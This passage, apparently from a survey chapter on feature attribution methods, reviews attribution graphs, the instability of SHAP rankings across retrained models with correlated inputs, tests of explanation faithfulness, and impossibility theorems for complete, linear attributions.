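Grouping the tokens into sentences makes the explanation shorter and keeps more of the text grammatical. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for models where only the output is available. Its experiments with biographies show that removing the important sentences may change little, because the model can produce a plausible answer from what it learned in training. A small effect from removing a sentence therefore does not prove that the model ignores the sentence when it is present.

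Models that reason before answering generate intermediate text, which can carry information from the prompt to the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) counts this indirect influence by linking every generated token to the prompt and to the tokens generated before it. For example, if a number in the prompt contributes 60% of a reasoning token's score, and that token contributes 50% of the answer's score, the number contributes 30% of the answer's score through this route. Adding these routes to five existing attribution methods improved results in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. Results on mathematical problems improved by 16%.

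Other recent comparisons also favour newer methods over Integrated Gradients, but less clearly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a combined measure of how well each method identified important tokens, Integrated Gradients scored about 62 for questions about a passage but only 11 for film reviews. The paper's own method did best on every dataset. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients was good at identifying explicit slurs in hateful messages but often missed the context that made other words hateful. The paper's own method always ranked first or second when the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens.

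These papers use different models, texts and measures, and each reports good results for the method it proposes. They make a reasonable case that plain gradients are no longer the best choice for long prompts, but they don't establish which of the newer methods is best.

### Attribution graphs

Token scores do not show what a model did with the tokens. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the word "Dallas" will probably get a high score whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer, Austin.

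In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for telling these apart. Their attribution graphs trace a prediction through learned internal features, which are patterns of activity rather than inputs. One such feature represents Texas. The method has four main steps.

1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the language model's MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers) using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It works much like the sparse autoencoders described earlier.
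2. Run the language model on one prompt and hold its attention weights fixed at the values they take. Each active feature then affects the sums of later features in a linear way, so its contribution to each is its activation times a fixed number.
3. Draw the features, tokens and possible answers as points, and the contributions as arrows between them. Add extra points for whatever the second network fails to reproduce.
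4. Remove the points and arrows that have little influence on the answer.

For the Dallas question, the graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer, because the researchers changed activity in the language model itself and not just in the graph.

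The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model did. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs do not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. The extra points for errors have no interpretation, and they sometimes account for much of the answer. Removing weak arrows makes a graph readable but can hide many small effects that matter together. The second network might also compute the same output in a different way from the original.

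Tracing contributions through the model's own neurons would avoid the errors that a second network introduces. This has become more attractive since 2026, when evidence emerged that individual neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. *Matryoshka attribution* cites recent work in which relevance propagation was effective at finding neurons that affect a language model's output. Following thousands of neurons at once would still be difficult.

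## Correlated inputs and retrained models: how stable the rankings are

The methods described so far explain one trained model. If a lender retrains its model with a different random seed, the predictions may hardly change, but the inputs can swap places in the importance ranking. The ten lasso runs on house values showed this for coefficients, and the same happens with SHAP values and shuffling.

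Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the Rashomon set a formal definition. An analyst chooses a family of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set then contains every model f in the family for which

expected error of f ≤ expected error of the reference model + ε

The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

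Correlated inputs make the models in this set more varied. In the earlier example, two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and only the first affects the outcome. If the noise has a variance of 1, the true coefficients, (1, 0), give a mean squared error of 1, and the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) give 1.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, both models are in the Rashomon set. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the second model's error would be 1.5, far outside the tolerance.

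Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on an input by dividing its error after shuffling that input by its original error. A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. The true model's reliance is 3 on the first input and 1 on the second. The model that splits the weight equally has reliances of about 1.5 and 1.4, and each pair of values is correct for its own model.

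### Boosting concentrates credit and forests spread it

How much a model relies on each of several correlated inputs depends partly on the training procedure. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosting. When inputs A and B carry nearly the same information, tiny differences in the sample determine which one the first tree splits on. If it splits on A, it removes much of the shared signal from the errors that the next tree predicts. B then has less to add, so later trees tend to keep using A.

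One simulation used groups of five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the leading input's share of its group's importance grew steadily as trees were added. Averaging the attributions of separately trained models with the same total number of trees kept the share flat.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a simplified theory of boosting in which the first of two correlated inputs to be chosen gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. The ratios measured in the paper were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the effect is real but much smaller than the formula predicts. In a random forest, one tree's choice does not affect the next tree's, so the differences average out and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

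Adding more trees does not stabilise a boosted model's ranking. In the first-mover experiments, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods, even when the inputs were uncorrelated, so correlation cannot be the whole explanation. But this model also predicted worse than the others.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England's model review division published a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog. They generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows, 50 inputs and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one kind and correlated in the other, where most correlations were weak (the median absolute value was about 0.20) and a few were stronger.

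On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and shuffling. They then compared the resulting rankings with the ranking of the true coefficients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. They repeated this 500 times.

Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the inputs were independent, but when they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, inputs among the true top three fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no effect often rose to the top.

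The true coefficients in Cickovic and Serafino's comparison describe the data, not the trained models, so the comparison does not establish their conclusion that the methods can obscure what really drives a model's behaviour. A model may rely on a correlated substitute for the input that has the effect. In the earlier simulation by Ayad and colleagues, the forest gave 51% of the importance to the input with no effect when the two inputs were perfectly correlated. A method that gave this input no credit would match the true formula but misdescribe the forest. Caraker and colleagues concede the same point about their own benchmark, noting that an attribution crediting only one of two correlated inputs is legitimate if the model uses only that input.

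A fairer test would compare each explanation with the fitted model, which is easiest for the linear regression. If the inputs are standardised and the noise has a variance of 1, a coefficient fitted to 50,000 rows would usually be within 0.03 of its true value, even if the other inputs explained 90% of the variation in its input. Shuffling and SHAP with marginal removal should then rank the inputs almost correctly. A poor ranking would therefore count against the explanation method, whereas for a forest it might come from the forest itself.

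The simulation is still a good warning for anyone who wants to learn about the data. If an economist uses one model's ranking to decide what drives defaults, it makes little difference whether the error came from the model or from the explanation.

### Why no single ranking fits every good model

The main theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
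- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the good models one explains.
- It is complete if it places one input above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions, which concerns their sum.)

If two nearly equally good models order a pair of inputs oppositely, no ranking can have all three properties.

To prove the theorem, suppose income has the larger attribution in model A and debt has the larger one in model B. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income above debt. Because the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for model B, but a ranking that is faithful to model B has to put debt above income, which is a contradiction. Ranking debt above income leads to the same contradiction with model A. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

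The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption, but it shows that a better attribution method would not solve the problem. Any method must give up one of the three properties, and which one depends on the purpose. A lender explaining a refusal can do without stability, because only one model made the decision. A biologist choosing genes to test wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining, and should accept ties.

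Correlated inputs can keep a stable order across retrained models if their importance differs enough. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on measurements of breast tumours. Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but quite different importance, and their flip rate was only 2%.

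Part of this instability came from the test data, because each model used a different split of the data into training and test cases. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 162 had a flip rate above 10% when the splits varied, and 102 did when only the seed varied.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which input ranked higher. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of those with 20 or more.

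A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs swaps places, so datasets with more inputs have many more chances to qualify. The paper's introduction states that the most important input changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that, since a swap between the 30th and 31st inputs would also count. The 68% figure shows that some instability is normal, but it doesn't show that most rankings are useless.

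### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average each input's importance over them. For any pair of inputs, let d be the difference between their importances in one model. With M models, the analyst computes

Z = |average of d| / (standard deviation of d / √M)

and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96.

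The number of models that must be averaged to rank two inputs reliably depends on how close the inputs are in importance. If Δ is the true average difference and σ is its standard deviation across models, averaging about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models keeps the chance of a wrong order below 5%. When σ is twice Δ, that is 11 models. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, the formula gives about 120, and averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The reported rate falls to zero for averages of 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was probably just one such average to examine.

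Reporting ties is essential, because two equally important inputs will almost never have exactly the same average. A tie may also mean only that there were too few models to tell the inputs apart.

Simple retraining seems to provide most of the benefit. The first-mover paper compared it with DASH, a more elaborate procedure that trains 200 models with varied settings and averages the SHAP values of up to 30 that use the inputs differently. With simulated inputs correlated at 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.958 for a single tuned model, 0.978 for simple retraining and 0.977 for DASH. The gains were much larger on the tumour data, where a single model scored 0.376, simple retraining about 0.86 and DASH 0.925.

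Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the models' signed SHAP values gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their predictions, provided the background cases are the same. A lender can therefore use the averaged values to explain decisions made with the averaged model, but not decisions made with only one of the 25 models, because the average might be nonzero for an input that this model ignores. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends the averaged ranking as a defensible explanation for regulators even when the deployed model stays the same. That may be reasonable for a general account of the data, but not for explaining why one applicant was refused.

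### Ranges, partial orders and groups

An average also hides how much the models differ. Fisher and colleagues instead report the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all the models in the Rashomon set. In the two-input example, the range covers at least 1.5 to 3 for the first input and 1 to 1.4 for the second.

They used this to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect its formula, so they examined a flexible family of models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that the family contains an accurate model that relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

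Such ranges can show which inputs are interchangeable. In a set of good models with few inputs, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found two neighbouring inputs with similar importance that seemed to stand in for each other. A single model would have shown only one of them. The best model can also be unrepresentative. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the best tree with rankings from the best 10,000. On the "bank" dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22, but using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised it to 0.64.

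How useful the ranges are depends on the tolerance that defines the set. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which extends the approach to several families of models at once, describes a set containing some trees that predicted worse than a constant. Shuffling an input improved some of these trees. Nobody would deploy them, so their importances should not widen the range.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep only the statements on which all good models agree. In their example, two inputs have symmetrical effects on the outcome, a third has a smaller effect and a fourth has none. They trained five neural networks and explained the same case with each. The average attributions were 4.65 for the second input and 3.90 for the first, so averaging alone would rank the second above the first, although the two are equivalent. Four networks gave that order, but the fifth,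 which had the second-lowest test error, reversed it. The partial order therefore leaves these two inputs unranked and places both above the third, which is above the fourth. This summary is cautious because a single model that disagrees can remove a statement, and a looser tolerance for what counts as a good model admits more models that may disagree.

Another solution is to report correlated inputs as a group. Take the two earlier models of house prices, one with €2,000 per square metre and the other with €1,000 per square metre plus €25,000 per room. For a house with two more rooms and 50 more square metres than average, the contributions are:

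| Model | Floor area | Rooms | Size of the house (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Second | €50,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |

The retrained models divide contributions differently among the correlated inputs, but the total for the group is similar across models. Measuring the group's importance requires adding the signed contributions before taking absolute values, because otherwise contributions that cancel would make the group look too important.

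Cickovic and Serafino also recommend grouping inputs, for example by socioeconomic status or credit behaviour, but they note that defining the groups can become a separate research task. Correlated inputs do not always form clear clusters. For example, input A may correlate strongly with B, and B with C, while A and C are only weakly related. A group total also does not show an applicant which input in the group to change. But for a general report on a model with many overlapping inputs, grouping seems the most useful of these remedies, because retraining is less likely to change the group totals substantially.

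### Different explanations of the same model

Explanations can also differ without retraining, because methods that sample at random, such as KernelSHAP and LIME, give slightly different scores each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran the same estimator on the same model and case and found that even the top-ranked input could change, including for high-confidence predictions. The usual measure of distance between two sets of scores can miss this, because a tiny change in scores is enough to swap the ranks of two inputs with similar scores.

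Analysts therefore need to know how large this noise is before they interpret a difference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured it by rerunning KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 cases with different seeds. It then tested the effect of changing how numbers such as age are represented. The change in age's attribution exceeded the noise in all six planned comparisons for KernelSHAP, but in only two of the six for LIME.

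Different methods disagree more. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought that score sizes could not be compared across methods.

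Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a neural network trained on data about COMPAS scores. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Sampling noise cannot explain all of this disagreement, because with only seven inputs, KernelSHAP could use all 128 possible sets of inputs and compute the Shapley values exactly.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. For example, in the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, the gradients are 2 and 1, so plain gradients rank x₁ first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 5, so it ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in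 an input, while gradient times input measures the input's contribution compared with a value of zero.

Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, remove inputs in the same way and match on other such choices. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as single pixels or whole patches. The units can matter a lot. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels.

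Few practitioners seem to resolve disagreements in this way. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had faced such disagreements in their work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, 36% had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only 14% suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. In a survey in *Position* (2026), 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which suggests that the situation has not improved much. Both samples may be unrepresentative, and the first was very small.

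When the participants saw two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition better. Choosing this way is risky when looking for faults in a model. Nobody expected the newsgroup classifier to rely on the word "Posting", so an explanation that matched intuition would have hidden the problem.

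## Testing whether attributions describe the model

Intuition is a poor way to choose between explanations, so researchers have looked for tests. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, whether or not the model's predictions are correct. Researchers usually can't compare attributions with the true contributions of each input, because those are what attribution methods are meant to find. Instead, they check for consequences that faithful attributions should have.

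### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement for attribution maps: if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised for over 95% of the training images but could only guess for new ones.

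Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of an image. Guided backpropagation gave the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after the weights of several layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled almost immediately, so the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero.

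This happens because both methods multiply a slope by the input's value or its distance from the baseline. Suppose a linear model has inputs of 10 and 0.1, and its two weights are independent random draws from the same normal distribution. The first input's contribution is larger in magnitude in over 99% of draws, but is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did respond to random weights. The early finding that popular methods are insensitive to the model therefore applies mainly to guided backpropagation and its variants.

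Passing the test proves little, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

The deletion test replaces inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the prediction falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image, adds pixels in the same order, and records how quickly the prediction rises. A faster change counts as evidence that the attributions are faithful to the model, but both tests need replacement values for the missing pixels.

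*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. It changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, using zeros, an average colour, noise and shuffled pixels, among others. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

They prove that this happens even with linear models. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are optimal if the test sets inputs to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds random noise. In the earlier model 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₂ to zero changes the output more than setting x₁ to zero, but adding 0.5 to x₁ changes it more than adding 0.5 to x₂. The test therefore favours whichever method removes inputs the same way it does.

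Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. It mostly gives high scores to methods that quickly make an empty image look normal to the network. For most replacements, the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the replacement. None of the existing replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Picard and colleagues generate a replacement for each network, designed to activate none of the features in its second-to-last layer, and report a better compromise between these two goals.

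### Deleting and retraining

A network that performs badly on damaged images because it has never seen any can be trained on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time.

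On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in the ordinary deletion test therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training images, not from lost information.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two of its variants, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did much better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found poor results for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy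 did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. GradCAM did well, perhaps only because its maps are smooth, so whole regions are removed.

These results are less damaging than they look, because ROAR evaluates a new model. That model can use a second copy of the removed information, as with the duplicated temperature column in the bicycle data. Its accuracy then stays the same, and a faithful map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

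### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also add a feature to the training data so that they know what the attributions should highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 before training, then tested the network on photographs of ships with the same patch. The more common the patch had been in training, the more often the network mistook these ships for dogs, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. The share of the top-scoring 10% of pixels that fell inside the patch also rose as the patch became more common.

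The check with the ships is essential because a model may not have learned the rule that produced its labels. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the inputs that determined the labels from those that influence the model. The Bank of England staff simulation did not make this distinction.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reduces the problem by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the correct class, so any credit it receives is probably an error. In real bird photographs, credit to the background could be correct, because a network might well use the sky or the branches.

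In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further and set the weights of small networks by hand, so the mechanism is known exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. In one, a yes/no input cancels the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, a value of zero matters, as in the earlier example of blood sugar. The benchmark also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

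These newer benchmarks are the most convincing tests, but their cases are simple. A method that finds a bright patch may still miss a subtle combination of 50 inputs. Knowing the mechanism also does not always determine the correct scores. For example, the model x₁ × x₂ is fully known, but splitting its output equally between the inputs is still a convention. For general logical formulas, Lee and colleagues provide no correct scores and instead measure how well a method's scores predict changes in the output.

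### When the tests disagree

Two common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how much of the prediction remains when only the highlighted inputs are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much is lost when they are deleted. Suppose a model gives applicants a 40% chance of approval for having a guarantor and adds 60 percentage points if they have both a high income and low debt. An applicant with all three has a 100% chance. One explanation highlights the guarantor and another the income. The guarantor explanation scores higher on sufficiency, because keeping only the guarantor leaves a 40% chance, while keeping only the income leaves 0%. The income explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting the income lowers the chance by 60 percentage points, while deleting the guarantor lowers it by 40.

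| Highlighted input | Chance if only this input is kept | Chance if only this input is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 40% | 60% |
| High income | 0% | 40% |

The guarantor is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the income is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures and a third, infidelity, can all contradict each other in this way. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effects of perturbing the inputs.

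Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete description. An evaluator also has to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. This seems right, so a report of high faithfulness is not much use without the name of the test. Sarpong and Commey point out, for example, that methods with the completeness property automatically pass any test of whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues also note that a model's provider can select explanations that are difficult to contest.

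### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen to a model's output if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that a large family of attribution methods cannot guarantee better predictions than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete (their scores add up, as before) and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

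A model with one input shows the problem:

f(x) = x(2 − x)

With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(0), which equals f(x) here. At x = 1.5, the score is +0.75, but the slope is −1, so raising x would lower the prediction. At x = 2, the score is 0, which suggests that x does not matter, even though the slope is −2.

The model f(x) = x/2 also gets a score of +0.75 at x = 1.5, but its slope is +0.5. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the prediction rises or falls as x increases.

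Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "rising" and "falling", using a decision rule that may involve chance. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that fit the first description, and its sensitivity is the lowest such probability among models that fit the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0, so the sum is 1 in either case. They prove that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can achieve a sum above 1 if the class of possible models is rich enough.

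The two models with a score of 0.75 illustrate the main idea of the proof. If a rule outputs "rising" with probability q for this score, it is right with probability q for x/2 and 1 − q for x(2 − x), and these add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any pair of descriptions and any complete and linear method by showing that one can fix the model's behaviour near the case and still give the input any score. For example, a model that equals 1 for x below 1 and x(2 − x) for all other x behaves just like x(2 − x) around x = 1.5. But its prediction at the baseline is 1 instead of 0, so the score changes from +0.75 to −0.25.

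The richness assumption makes this possible. It requires that, for any behaviour near the case that interests the user, the class includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Some baseline values must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, as they nearly always do.

In recourse, which means finding changes that would improve a person's result, the sign of an input's SHAP value does not reliably show whether a refused applicant should raise or lower that input. A score near zero also does not establish that the model ignores a spurious input, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

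The theorem covers only the worst case, so the scores could still work for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

### Experiments on eight datasets

They also trained ten neural networks with different seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they tried to tell from the attributions whether raising an input would increase the prediction and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to that input. To find the correct answers, they varied the input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the predictions.

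SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because they describe the model near the case being explained. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but these results seem less important because each question was about a single pixel, and people rarely need to know what one pixel does.

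*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar result on a different problem. It compared attributions for 116 internal features, found by a sparse autoencoder, with the effects of changing those features directly. For a linear probe (a simple model that reads the features), SHAP's rank correlation was 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

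### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then answering it by running the model. To find out whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, the lender can enter several higher incomes and look at the predictions, as in an ICE curve.

They calculate how many predictions such a check needs. Suppose inputs and outputs run from 0 to 1, and the output never changes faster than the input. The user wants to know whether changing the input by up to 0.05 can move the output by more than 0.01. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

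1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

so five predictions are enough for a 92% chance. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 predictions for a 90% chance. This is still feasible for many models, but 100 pixels would be out of reach without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem does not apply if the possible models are simple enough. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients correctly show the direction of every effect in a linear model if one takes the baseline into account. Knowledge about the data or the training procedure might also rule out the models on which these methods fail, although the experiments suggest that ordinary training does not reliably rule them out.

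The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are wrong as comparisons with a baseline. For x(2 − x), the prediction is 0.75 higher at 1.5 than at the baseline of 0. A lender who wants to know why an applicant's score differs from the average needs this kind of comparison, and completeness is a sensible requirement for it. But it is a mistake to treat the comparison as advice about what to change.

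### The logical case against SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva instead criticise SHAP because it can give an irrelevant input a larger score than a relevant one. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, meaning a sufficient reason with no unnecessary inputs, and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose a lender approves all existing customers. It approves new customers with a job if their salary is adequate, and new customers without a job if their savings are adequate. Half of the applicants have each characteristic, independently of the others. A new customer with a job, an adequate salary and adequate savings is approved. This approval has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is having a job and an adequate salary, and the other is having an adequate salary and adequate savings. Being a new customer is irrelevant because changing it could never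 reverse the approval.

| Input | Relevant? | SHAP value | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate salary | Yes | +0.292 | 0.667 |
| Adequate savings | Yes | +0.083 | 0.167 |
| Has a job | Yes | 0 | 0.167 |
| New customer | No | −0.125 | 0 |

Having a job gets a score of zero because it helps when only the salary is known and hurts by the same amount when only the savings are known. Being new gets a larger score, although it did not contribute to the approval.

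*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports how often this happens across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs. An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in 61.72% of the functions, a relevant input gets a score of zero in 11.90%, and an irrelevant input gets the largest score in 1.90%. But a function counts toward these percentages even if the problem occurs in only one of its 16 possible cases. The paper reports 105,184 rankings in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one, so they occur in at most about 10% of the roughly one million cases. These functions also may not resemble the ones that lenders or doctors use.

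The proposed repair, shown in the last column of the table, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant inputs then always get zero. Checking this guarantee exactly is impractical for very complex models, so a prototype called nuSHAP checks it only against a sample of cases, such as the training data.

Marques-Silva compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. These results show only that the two methods differ. Marques-Silva's conclusion that SHAP's results are very poor depends on assuming that nuSHAP's definition is the correct one.

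The Shapley axioms give no basis for choosing between SHAP and the repaired scores, because both are Shapley values. Deng and colleagues describe the uniqueness of Shapley values as a strong theoretical justification, and argue that theory is needed because no experimental test of faithfulness is widely accepted as objective. Marques-Silva agrees that Shapley's theory is sound and objects only to using average predictions as the payout.

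A better defence, as with the applicant who had a guarantor, is that the two scores measure different things. Being new lowers an applicant's chance of approval on average, and −0.125 reflects this. The repaired score describes what guaranteed this particular approval. One weakness is that it ignores any set of inputs that allows even a single exception, including a set that secures approval in 99.9% of cases. It still seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know what settled the decision.

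## From the model's inputs to the effects of a policy

A lender can enter a higher income into its model to see how the prediction changes. A government that wants fewer defaults needs to know whether fewer people would default if their incomes rose. An attribution that describes the model perfectly can still be wrong about the effect of income on defaults. Some policy decisions do not depend on such an effect, however, and for those a good prediction may be enough.

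### Umbrellas and rain dances

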